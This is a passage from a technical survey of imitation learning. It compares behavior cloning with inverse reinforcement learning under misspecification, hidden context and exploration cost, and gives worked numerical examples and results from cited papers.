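If BC's loss counts wrong actions, all of these policies score the same. With log loss, BC reproduces the expert's proportions and stops half the time, and more demonstrations only make the 50% estimate more precise. An IRL learner's rollouts contain collisions, which never appear in the demonstrations. They also contain some needless stops, but these change the trajectory much less. If the candidate rewards cover both collisions and delays, the learner comes closest to the expert by stopping most of the time.

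The car makes only one decision here, so its advantage from rollouts does not come from avoiding errors that compound over a long episode. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, prove a related result for problems with a horizon of 1, in which a language model (the student) gives one complete response to each prompt. Offline imitation can fail there because the expert rarely produces responses the student can learn. If an expert solves 99% of problems by a method too intricate for the student and 1% by a simple one, 100 demonstrations contain about one solution the student could use. The interactive student writes its own response and queries the probability the expert assigns to it, so it is a learner with a queryable expert, like DAgger, and not an IRL learner.

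Zhang and colleagues also tested the realizable case on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. They made each expert by training a base model with reinforcement learning, so that a student starting from the same base model could represent the expert's policy. Plain cloning matched the expert, and interaction improved neither accuracy nor training speed. With training examples from outside the model family, such as solutions by a much stronger model, cloning fell well short. But those examples differed in style as well as in how well the student could represent them, and the interactive method was run only with the reproducible expert. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that cloning suffices under realizability than that interaction fixes misspecification.

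Misspecification also brings back a dependence on the horizon T that log loss had removed. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that, in the worst case, there is little hope for efficient algorithms that do much better than a factor proportional to T between the learner's error and that of the best policy in its class. The paper leaves open whether interaction or access to the expert gets around this barrier.

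### Few demonstrations, too much computation

If computation were free, a learner could do nearly as well as its policy class allows from a modest number of demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* proves this with an algorithm called STILE (Scheffé tournament imitation learning). For every pair of policies in the class, STILE finds the function of states and actions whose average differs most between the two. It then picks the policy whose averages on all these functions are closest to the expert's. With N state-action pairs from the expert, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the last term,

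J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 3T · min over π′ in Π: ‖d_π′ − d_{π_E}‖₁ + T · √( log|Π| / N )

Here d counts visits to state-action pairs, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. (The original result is for endless episodes with discounting, where an effective horizon replaces T.) The second term shrinks with more data. The first term comes from misspecification and grows only linearly with T. If the closest policy in the class is 0.01 from the expert and T is 100, the first term is 3 points.

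STILE is impractical because it needs the state distribution of every policy, which requires known dynamics, and because it has to compare every pair of policies. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

No algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. The same paper adapts a lower bound by Jia and colleagues, in which the policy class can have any size up to 2^T and the expert lies outside it. To get within 1/4 of the best return, a learner needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, whether it queries an expert who gives exact Q-values or a simulator that can start from any state and returns the true reward. With T = 20 steps, that can mean about a million queries. Efficient imitation under misspecification therefore needs a further assumption, for DAgger as well as for IRL.

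### Policy completeness

The assumption in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* concerns how well the policy class can improve on its own members. Write A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) for the *advantage* of an action, the return it gains over the current policy's usual choice. For a policy π and a candidate reward f, the shortfall of the class is

ε(π, f) = E_expert[ max over a: A(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π: E_expert[ A(s, π′) ]

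Both averages are over the states the expert visits, and A(s, π′) is the average advantage of the actions that π′ picks. The first term is the improvement available from choosing the best action separately in every state, and the second is the improvement available to a single policy in the class. The *reward-agnostic policy completeness error*, ε_Π, is the largest shortfall over all policies in Π and all candidate rewards. Taking the maximum over rewards makes the error "reward-agnostic", which is necessary because the learned reward keeps changing during training.

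At the intersection, someone who understood the signals would lose nothing, while the car's best option, always stopping, loses 0.5 on average. The intersection makes up one step in 100, so the shortfall averaged over all steps is 0.005. Steps at which the car can take the best action add nothing to the shortfall, even if its action differs from the expert's.

The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, is a dual IRL method that starts its training rollouts from chosen states. With unlimited expert data and n reward updates, the average of its policies satisfies

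J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · ε_Π + T² · ε_RL + T · √( ln|F| / n )

where ε_RL is the error tolerance of the inner loop. If 0.005 is the largest shortfall for the car, the first term is 0.5, exactly the loss from always stopping. The last term vanishes with more reward updates. The factor T² has not disappeared, but it now multiplies an error that more practice can reduce, whereas no amount of practice or data removes a misspecification error.

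The bound grows linearly with the episode length T only if ε_Π stays constant as T increases, and ε_Π can itself be as large as T. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than T, so the first term is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. The definition of ε_Π is also stricter than the proof requires, because it compares the policy class with the best possible action under every candidate reward instead of with the expert's action. As a result, ε_Π can be positive even if the class contains the expert's policy.

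The paper notes that the condition ignores whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, as in CLIFF. Only the policy class can be misspecified, since the proof still requires the true reward to be among the candidates. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about IRL results under misspecification in general.

### Where to practice

Some IRL methods start rollouts from states in the demonstrations, so the learner does not have to find those states by exploration. These are the right states to practice in if the learner can reproduce the expert, but if it cannot, they can be the wrong ones for two reasons.

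The learner may be unable to reach the states that the expert visits. A humanoid robot could learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get itself to that point, so its own episodes would never call for the skill. The learner may also reach the expert's states but be unable to continue as the expert would. A robot arm without a sense of touch can bring a peg close to a hole, but it may not be able to insert the peg as a person does, and so may commit to a plan that it can't complete.

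*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* proposes that the learner practice instead in states visited by the best policy it can carry out, the one in Π with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other recordings, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body, may cover its states. The paper measures coverage by C_B, the largest ratio of how often the best achievable policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the recordings.

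C_B has to be fairly small for the extra recordings to help. In the paper's analysis with limited data, the misspecification term is multiplied by about 1 + √(c/N) with N expert pairs alone, where c is the logarithm of the number of policies times the number of rewards. With M other pairs added, the factor becomes C_B · (1 + √(c/(N + M))). If c = 1,000, N = 100 and M = 10,000, the extra recordings help when C_B is below about 3.2. A single state that the best achievable policy visits often but the recordings rarely include can push C_B above that limit.

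The experiments compared three IRL methods that differed only in where their training rollouts started. One started them where real episodes start, FILTER started them in the expert's states, and GUITAR started them in states from a policy the learner could carry out.

In the first test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to get through a small maze. The expert took the upper corridor for a reward of 1.0. A block closed that corridor in the learner's maze, so the learner could only take the lower one, for a reward of 0.9. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In a milder version, the learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, before it could reach the second half of the maze. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER in this version too, but its advantage was smaller.

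The other tests changed the learner's body. The humanoid's right thigh became 50% thicker and its right foot 33% larger, and its hips and left knee had different ranges of motion. The ant's leg segments grew by 38%. FILTER couldn't run because the learner's body couldn't take the expert's poses. GUITAR learned faster than IRL with ordinary starting states, and BC consistently did badly, even with 100,000 state-action pairs from the expert.

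Two choices made these tests easier for GUITAR. First, its practice states came from a policy that reinforcement learning had already trained in the learner's own maze or body, so the learner started from states along a known solution. The main experiments therefore show that the choice of practice states matters a great deal, but they do not show how to find good ones without first solving the task. Second, in the blocked maze, the learned reward depended only on the ant's horizontal position. A reward based on the full position could have penalized the lower corridor simply because the expert never used it. As in the DANTE example, the learner could take a different route only because the designer had ruled out rewards that would penalize that route.

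### Information that only the expert has

Sometimes the learner cannot match the expert at the start of an episode but could do so later in it. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study problems with a hidden *context*, which the environment draws at the start of each episode and keeps fixed. The expert knows the context, but the learner has to work it out from its *history*, the states and actions so far.

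Giving a cloned policy access to the history, which seems like the obvious remedy, often makes it repeat its own last action. This is called the *latching effect*. Researchers have reported it in driving policies for steering, braking and acceleration. Spencer and colleagues describe one case, a car that keeps braking because it has just braked.

Swamy and colleagues explain the effect with a problem from Ortega and colleagues. A machine has five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each press, a light shows whether the button was correct, but the light is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct button and usually presses it. The learner can estimate the context c from its history in two ways:

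cloned: P(c | history) ∝ P(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

on-policy: P(c | history) ∝ P(c) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The first formula treats each past action as evidence about the context c. This is correct for the demonstrations, because the expert knew c when choosing the actions. When the learner acts, only the light, not its own presses, gives information about c, so the second formula leaves out the action probabilities.

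Suppose that the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and that the light is right 80% of the time. The learner presses a random button, and the light shows "wrong". The on-policy formula lowers the probability that this button is correct from 20% to 6%. The cloned formula raises it to 69% because it treats the learner's guess as an expert's choice. An expert is 36 times as likely to press a button if it is correct, while the light is only four times as likely to show "wrong" if the button is incorrect. If the learner presses the same button again and the light again shows "wrong", the cloned formula raises the probability to 95%.

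With these numbers, the light outweighs the learner's earlier presses only if its error rate is below about 2% to 3%, by a rough calculation. Simulations by Swamy and colleagues show a similarly abrupt change in the learner's behavior. They ran both learners for 2,000 presses at many settings of the two error rates and averaged the results over 100 trials. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the light carried any information. The cloned learner matched the expert at some settings, but at others it repeated its first random choice forever and was right in only one episode out of five. It succeeded over a wider range of light error rates when the expert made more mistakes, because a less reliable expert's actions are weaker evidence.

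Both learners applied Bayes' rule using the expert's true action probabilities, so this experiment tests the logic of the two formulas rather than any training algorithm. For learners that match the expert statistically, Swamy and colleagues prove guarantees under three conditions:

- The history must eventually reveal enough about the context, so that a function of the history can stand in for each candidate reward or Q-function that depends on the context.
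- Early mistakes must be recoverable, as they are with the buttons, where a wrong press has no lasting effect.
- The policy class must contain a history-based policy whose matching errors go to zero as the episode goes on.

The long-run loss per step is then at most ε_rew for IRL and μ · ε_on for a learner that queries the expert. Each ε is the error that remains late in a long episode, so early mistakes do not affect either bound. The bound for BC is the sum of its errors over all steps, which can grow without limit even if the errors shrink to zero.

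CLIFF shows how that can happen. If a policy steps off the edge at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), its error goes to zero, but the chance that it is still on the edge after 99 steps is 1 in 100. Over longer episodes, it spends nearly all its time at the bottom. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also obtains a bound that grows with T² for imitation with hidden information when the expert cannot be queried.

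Swamy and colleagues then tested neural networks on two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed. In one, the learner could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the other, it found out the target speed at step 200 of 1,000. The learners had 25 demonstrations, and some could look back over the last five steps. This short history lowered BC's return on average, while DAgger's did not drop sharply. Late in the episode, DAgger with the history predicted the expert's actions in the states it visited better than DAgger without it.

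These results confirm that history can harm a cloned policy, but they don't test IRL, because DAgger, unlike IRL, queries the expert during training. The evidence for IRL in this work is the theorem. DAgger also received much more expert data. On the first task, the expert labeled nine rounds of 20 rollouts, or 180 trajectories beyond the original 25.

### Learning the expert's values instead of its actions

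A learner can match the expert's return without reproducing every detail of its behavior. An expert may pass an obstacle on the left or the right depending on something irrelevant, such as the billboard behind it. A policy class must be able to represent that rule to contain the expert's policy, but the expert's Q-function only has to assign both sides the same value.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) construct problems where this difference is very large. The state includes n irrelevant bits, and the expert uses a complicated function of them to choose between two equally good actions. A policy class that covers all such experts needs at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits to specify one of its members, which is 1,013 bits when n is 10. A class of Q-functions with two parameters covers them all. The example concerns only how hard it is to represent the expert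 exactly. The task itself is easy, since always taking the same action would be optimal.

Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), needs a class of Q-functions that contains the expert's, but not a policy class that contains the expert's policy. It starts from the form of the performance difference lemma that averages over the learner's states, and replaces the unknown Q-function with the worst candidate. Like forward training, it learns one step of the episode at a time:

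```
for t = 1 … T:
    run the policies for steps 1 … t−1 many times
    ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step t
    π ← uniform over actions
    repeat K times:
        Q ← candidate that most favors the expert's actions over π's
        π ← π · exp(η · Q), rescaled to sum to 1
    policy for step t ← average of the K versions of π
```

Learning one step at a time keeps the states fixed while the policy for that step changes. The number of expert queries that OVI needs to bring its loss below Δ is of order

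T⁵ · R⁴ · log|A| · log|Q| / Δ⁴

where R is the largest possible return, |A| is the number of actions and |Q| is the number of candidate Q-functions. The size of the policy class does not appear. The price is a steep dependence on everything else. Halving Δ takes 16 times as many queries, or four times as many if the class of Q-functions is convex.

OVI queries the expert in states the learner visits, so its gains cannot be attributed to ordinary IRL. Viano and colleagues also treat IRL as a separate setting. The table gives their results for problems with more than one step. "Yes" means the data required grows only polynomially with the horizon, the accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the class.

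| The learner has a class that contains | Offline | With expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| the true reward | no | no |
| the expert's Q-function | no | yes (OVI) |
| the expert's policy | yes (BC) | yes (DAgger) |

The "no" for offline learning in the second row holds even for very small classes of Q-functions. Viano and colleagues prove that with two steps and only two candidate Q-functions, an offline learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to |S|/Δ, where |S| is the number of states.

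For learners that derive their policy from candidate Q-functions, unlimited demonstrations may not be enough. Suppose an expert always goes left at a fork where both roads are equally good for it. A learner that relies on values has no reason to prefer either road, so it goes right half the time. There it faces a second choice that no demonstration covers. If it guesses, it gets that choice wrong half the time and so loses a quarter of the return on average. A cloned policy would have copied the left turn. A learner that can query the expert needs to ask only once on the right-hand road.

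Viano and colleagues ran experiments on four small control tasks from the Gymnasium library, repeating each run with 50 random seeds. The expert and the learners were networks with two hidden layers. The expert had 64 units per layer, and the learners had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels on their own trajectories. With 64 units per layer, BC and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learners shrank, while OVI had the best returns across the range of widths and still did well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns Q-functions, generally declined faster than OVI.

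Combining interaction with value learning seems to matter, at least on these simple tasks. Interaction alone doesn't explain OVI's advantage over DAgger, which also queried the expert, and learning values alone doesn't explain its advantage over SPOIL. The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover.

In another test, on an artificial problem with many equally good policies, OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. The distance between OVI's trajectories and the expert's stayed constant, so OVI learned to do as well as the expert without behaving like it.

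### A known reward with unknown dynamics

The result in the first row of the table seems unfavorable to IRL, which relies on a class of candidate rewards. Viano and colleagues prove this result for two-step problems with deterministic transitions, where the class contains only the true reward. Even then, a learner that can both act and query the expert may need a number of episodes proportional to |S|/Δ.

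A reward shows which states are good but not how to reach them. A learner might face 1,000 intersections, each with two roads, only one of which leads to a destination worth 1 point. Every episode starts at a random intersection, and knowing the right road at one doesn't help predict the right road at another. Even though the learner knows exactly what the destination is worth, it can only learn the way from an intersection by trying a road there or asking the expert. To bring its expected loss down to 0.1, it has to know the right road at about 800 intersections, because it will guess wrong at about half of the other 200.

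This is consistent with the results for MB-AIL, where the number of demonstrations needed depends on the reward class and the number of interactions depends on the class of dynamics models. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible road maps here, so the natural logarithm of the number of models is 693, close to the number of intersections. Under the theorem, a learner needs either many expert queries or many interactions, and MB-AIL uses many interactions. If the road network were more regular, for example if the right-hand road always led to the destination, the class of models would be small and a few episodes would be enough. A learner that already has the map needs no episodes, since it can look up which road leads to the reward.

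## The cost of repeated reinforcement learning

A learner that knows the reward may still need many episodes to learn how to earn it. In IRL the reward keeps changing, so the learner may have to search for a good policy again after each update, while BC never does this search. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these reinforcement learning runs as the most resource-intensive part of any IRL method.

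### One run of each method

A BC run requires demonstrations and gradient steps on a fixed dataset. An IRL run requires demonstrations too, along with steps in the environment and updates to the reward, the policy and usually a *critic* (a network that estimates Q). It also needs a simulator, or a real robot or car that is allowed to fail.

Ren and colleagues ran both methods on simulated locomotion tasks, with an improved version of GAIL as the adversarial baseline. Their settings for Humanoid imply the following totals:

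| | BC | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs from the expert | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Environment steps | none | 1,000,000 |
| Policy updates | 300,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Critic updates | none | about 1,000,000 |
| Rounds of reward updates | none | 100 |

The million steps may not include all the interaction. In a similar experiment in 2023, Swamy and colleagues counted only the steps used for policy training, but they also collected four fresh trajectories for the reward update in each of 200 rounds. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so these trajectories could add up to 800,000 steps. However, the million steps were a budget, and fewer might have been enough.

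Ren and colleagues expected BC to match the expert with this much data, so they made the tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. On the unmodified tasks, the extra million steps would probably have helped very little.

Running times are available for other tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, timed several IRL methods, including AIRL, a relative of GAIL. Their own method starts from a cloned *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They report their method's running time with and without this first stage, and the difference gives the time needed for cloning:

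| Task | Cloning (hours) | AIRL (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.27 | 1.57 | 6 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 0.53 | 4.83 | 9 |
| Small maze | 0.15 | 1.38 | 9 |
| Large maze | 0.38 | 6.88 | 18 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 0.35 | 9.55 | 27 |

These ratios are only a rough guide. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) warns that such timings depend heavily on hyperparameters and implementation details. Chen and colleagues also wanted to show that the loop is slow.

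Their results also suggest that the loop is slow even without an environment. An offline version of maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), which learns from a fixed dataset but still alternates between reward and policy, took 6.83 hours on the kitchen tasks. Small problems can be slow as well. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one outer iteration of ML-IRL took an average of 510 seconds on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. That is about 170 iterations a day. Bayesian IRL, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one, can take even longer. Its original form solves a planning problem for every reward it considers, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that there may be thousands of them.

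### Searching a tree for one rewarded leaf

In the worst case, the number of environment interactions the inner loop needs grows exponentially with the horizon. Swamy and colleagues prove this in their 2023 paper with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. There are |A| actions at each of T steps, so the tree has |A|^T leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else.

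An IRL learner that reaches the wrong leaf gets no reward and no information about which action was wrong, so it can only rule out that leaf and try another. Swamy and colleagues conclude that both dual and primal IRL need a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T to get within half of the best possible return.

A fast simulator helps only with short horizons. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, simulated a humanoid robot at up to about 728,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card. With two actions, trying every path at that speed would take:

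| Horizon T | Paths | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 seconds |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2,450 years |

BC needs one demonstration in either case. The demonstration shows the correct action in every state along the expert's path, and a policy that copies those actions never leaves the path. The standard IRL program uses the same demonstration only to choose the reward, not to guide the inner loop's search for a policy. Methods that use the expert's states and actions in the search can avoid much of the searching.

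Most real problems are easier than this tree, partly because a learned reward usually gives partial credit. If the reward is 1 at every state along the expert's path, not just the last one, the learner finds out immediately whether a turn was right. It then needs at most two tries at each level, or 40 in total for T = 20 and 100 for T = 50. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) points out that rewards based on a discriminator are not sparse.

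Different paths also often lead to the same state. If the outcome depended only on how many left turns the learner had taken so far, the 20-step problem would have 231 states and the 50-step problem 1,326. A planner that knows the transitions could work backward from the last step and evaluate each state once. Swamy and colleagues note that highly optimized planners, or methods that compute a controller directly, make the inner loop efficient for some problems. But these methods need a usable model of the environment, and without one the learner may have to use trial and error.

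Ordinary IRL can still fail in practice because exploration is too hard. Ren and colleagues tested a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a large maze to reach a goal. Their standard adversarial baseline scored zero, even though it started from a cloned policy, while BC scored above zero. This result shows that a learned reward is not always informative enough to guide the search, but it doesn't show that the amount of exploration required was exponential.

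### Why the search starts again

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, so the learner has to find a good policy only once. In IRL, the outer loop replaces the reward when the learner earns as much under it as the expert does, because that reward no longer distinguishes the two.

The new reward only has to give the expert a higher score than the learner's earlier policies, so another policy may score higher than the expert. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree in which the expert isn't optimal under any candidate reward. The learner finds the leaf with the highest reward, the next update moves that reward to a neighboring leaf, and the learner has to search the tree again.

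In a larger tree, the new best leaf may be on the other side of the first fork. The learner then has to change its first action, and everything it learned about later turns on the old side becomes useless. If each of 100 reward updates caused a full search of the 20-step tree, the learner would try about 100 million paths instead of one million. The policy would also jump between parts of the tree, the same instability that the entropy term reduces in small problems.

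Ren and colleagues looked for this effect in a primal method during its first 100,000 environment interactions. They measured the gap between the expert's return and the learner's under the current reward. The learner slowly improved on each reward, but the reward updates repeatedly widened the gap again by exposing new differences between the learner and the expert.

This is direct evidence that the target moves, but it doesn't measure how many interactions the movement wastes. With one reward update every 10,000 steps, 100,000 interactions would include only about ten updates. The gap can also grow without any change in the policy, because the discriminator has become better at recognizing the learner. A comparison with a learner trained on one fixed reward would separate the extra interactions caused by the moving target from those ordinarily needed to learn to walk.

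### Small policy steps

GAIL updates its policy in small steps instead of solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every reward, which can save a great deal of repeated work. But Ren and colleagues argue that any adversarial IRL method may still have to solve a hard exploration problem at least once.

They argue that even if the outer loop picked the true reward in the first round and never changed it, GAIL's inner steps would still amount to ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, which in the worst case requires exploring the whole environment.

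A policy gradient makes actions more likely if reward followed them, so as long as every rollout earns zero, there is nothing to reinforce, whatever the gradient step size. In the 20-step tree, a policy that turns at random reaches the rewarded leaf about once in a million episodes. With a budget of a million environment steps, or 50,000 episodes, it has less than a 5% chance of ever reaching that leaf.

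Averaging the rewards from all earlier rounds, as the primal algorithm in Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper does, doesn't remove the problem either. After several rounds, more than one leaf carries reward, so the learner finds a rewarded leaf sooner. But the outer loop may have chosen some leaves more often than others, so the learner can't tell whether it has found the best one without checking the rest.

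### Instability and tuning

The training requirements described so far are for a single run with good settings, and finding those settings takes further runs. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a common setup. They describe GAIL as difficult to apply, partly because adversarial training is unstable, and their main recommendation is to consider non-adversarial methods.

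In the same year, Orsini and colleagues published a much larger study of adversarial imitation. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied more than 50 design choices. One of the most important was whether and how the program rescales its observations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This choice often mattered much more than the reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. Depending on the task, rescaling could greatly improve the result or make it much worse.

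The settings also interact. A discriminator that becomes too accurate makes the policy harder to train, so designers often add a *regularizer*, which limits how closely the discriminator fits its data. Without one, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. With most regularizers, the discriminator's learning rate hardly mattered. Comparing regularizers at a single learning rate could therefore mislead a designer. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, regularizers made little difference, so tests on those tasks would not have revealed the problem.

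Starting from a cloned policy to save interaction helped very little in most of the environments that Orsini and colleagues tested. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after training began, because the first updates relied on a critic and a discriminator with random initial weights.

Some settings can also make the imitation look better than it is. GAIL's reward is always positive, so the learner earns more in longer episodes. On tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, this rewards the robot for staying upright whether or not it moves like the expert. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, but the advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues corrected for episode length.

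The best settings for one source of demonstrations may not suit another. AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from a trained program, but GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations. The human results cover only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand. They are still a reason to be careful with the evidence on adversarial imitation, most of which uses demonstrations from programs.

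Orsini and colleagues compared settings by roughly the performance a designer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. If each run takes a million steps, getting one usable policy takes 13 million. The real number could be higher, because they chose the best runs using the true reward, which a designer who needs imitation learning doesn't have.

BC also needs tuning. Swamy and colleagues found that careful tuning raised its scores on small and medium mazes well above those usually reported. But each tuning trial requires only a supervised training run, and the designer can check the prediction error on held-out demonstrations without running the policy. That check can miss rare but serious mistakes, so a careful designer would still run the final policy a few times.

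Later work has made adversarial training more reliable. Ren and colleagues' baseline changes GAIL's loss function, reinforcement learning algorithm and optimizer, and adds a regularizer. On Humanoid, it did far better after a million interactions than a popular implementation of GAIL. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that most attempts to stabilize training have focused on the discriminator, and that the formula for turning its output into a reward also matters. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports strong performance for regularization strengths between 0.1 and 1 but worse results at 2. That tenfold range leaves some room for error, though the test varied only one setting of one method.

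### When simulated practice is cheaper than demonstrations

A natural reply to all this is that computers are cheap and experts are not. If a million simulated steps cost less than an afternoon of an expert's time, inefficient exploration may not matter. IRL is the cheaper choice if

(n_BC − n_IRL) · d > K · M · c + F

Here n_BC and n_IRL are the numbers of demonstrations that BC and IRL need to reach the same performance, and d is the cost of one demonstration. K is the number of IRL runs, including tuning runs, M is the number of environment steps per run, and c is the cost of one step and its associated updates. F is the cost of building the simulator. The formula omits the cost of training BC, which is usually small in comparison.

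Suppose a demonstration costs $2.50 and an hour of computing costs $1. Thirteen AIRL runs on the kitchen tasks, at 9.55 hours each, would cost about $124, so IRL would have to save about 50 demonstrations to break even. If building the simulator added $5,000, IRL would have to save about 2,050 demonstrations.

In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL saved about 21 demonstrations on Hopper. At the invented prices used here, that saving is worth less than the computing would cost. On Humanoid, GAIL saved more than 160 demonstrations, enough to cover the cost of the runs but not a new simulator. The answer would be very different if the demonstrations took a surgeon's time, which is more expensive.

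Faster simulators reduce only part of c. The speed of 728,000 steps per second includes computing observations and rewards but no learning. A million steps would take 1.4 seconds at that speed, but network updates can take much longer. Orsini and colleagues cut training time by a factor of two to three just by sending eight batches of data to the processor at once. This changed only how the updates ran, so the updates must have taken at least half of the original training time.

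Interaction costs much more without a simulator. Al-Hafez and colleagues run their policies on a real humanoid at 50 steps per second. At that rate, a million steps would take 5.6 hours and 13 such runs about 72 hours, plus the time to stand the robot up after each fall and to repair it. The cost c also includes broken parts and a person to watch the robot, and on a public road it would include the risk to other people.

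The left side of the formula is uncertain too. If describing the expert's goals takes as much data as describing its behavior, n_BC − n_IRL may be zero or negative, and no simulator is cheap enough to make IRL the less expensive choice. If the learner can't reproduce the expert's actions, BC may never reach the required performance, however many demonstrations it gets. The price of a demonstration then doesn't matter, and the designer only has to decide whether the better policy is worth the cost of the interaction.

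## Using the expert's states and data to shorten the search

Expert demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, but standard IRL uses them only to choose the reward. Swamy and colleagues compare having this information to knowing some waypoints on the shortest path through a maze. Since 2023, several methods have also used it in the inner loop. Some start training rollouts in states the expert visited, some train on the expert's transitions along with the learner's, and some assign low values to actions that don't appear in their data.

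### Keeping up with the expert

All of these methods rely on the fact that the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each proposed reward, and doesn't need the best policy for it. Suppose a proposed reward gives the expert 800 points per episode, while the best possible policy would earn 1,100 by driving somewhere the expert never goes. An ordinary dual algorithm searches for the 1,100-point policy, but a policy that scores 800 already matches the expert.

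The earlier proof that the average policy approaches the expert assumed that each policy π_i is optimal for its round's reward f_i. It used optimality only to show that the expert can't outscore π_i. Ren and colleagues replace that assumption with a weaker condition, *expert-relative regret*. A method for choosing policies meets the condition if, for any sequence of rewards f₁ … f_N,

Σᵢ [ J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ] ≤ Reg_π(N)

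Let Reg_f(N) be the regret of the reward updates over N rounds, measured per step of the episode, and let π̄ be the even mixture of the N policies. If the true reward r is among the candidates, then

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Reg_π(N)/N + T · Reg_f(N)/N

The proof takes four lines:

```
J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r)
   = average of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π_i, r) ]
   ≤ max over f in F of the average of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π_i, f) ]
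   ≤ average of [ J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ] + T · Reg_f(N)/N
   ≤ Reg_π(N)/N + T · Reg_f(N)/N
```

The first line holds because the mixture follows a single policy throughout each episode, and the second because r is one of the candidates. The third is the no-regret property of the reward updates, and the last is the new condition. If both regrets grow more slowly than N, the gap goes to zero.

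The condition applies to the average over rounds, so a learner that falls 50 points short in one round can make up for it in the next. The 2023 proofs by Swamy and colleagues required the learner to meet the condition in every round. Neither version provides a way to meet it without a long search, and the methods differ in how they use the demonstrations to avoid one.

### Starting from the expert's states

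MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), from Swamy and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. For each step t, from T down to 1, it does the following:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert reached at step t.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
3. After many such rollouts, choose the policy for step t with the smallest gap to the expert under the worst candidate reward.

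Suppose the only reward in the 20-step tree is at the expert's leaf. The learner first starts at the last step, one turn from the reward, and needs at most two tries to find the right turn. It then starts at step 19, two turns away, but it already knows the second turn, so it again needs at most two tries. Working back to the root this way takes at most 40 tries, compared with about a million if every rollout starts at the root.

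The general guarantee is less dramatic. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, MMDP needs at most

T³|A|² / ε²

interactions to bring the error at one step down to ε. An episode's total reward can vary by about T. Because the learner tries its actions at random, a result may also have to count |A| times to represent a policy that always picks that action. Estimating an average with a range of T|A| to within ε takes about (T|A|/ε)² rollouts, and each rollout can last T steps.

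MMDP does this T times. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the totals are:

| Interactions, without constants or logarithms | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| MMDP, one step of the policy | 3.2 million | 50 million |
| MMDP, all T steps | 64 million | 2.5 billion |
| Worst case for ordinary IRL, 2^T | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At T = 20, the bound on MMDP's interactions is about 60 times higher than the number needed to try every path. The two are about equal at T = 28, and at T = 50 the bound is about 450,000 times lower.

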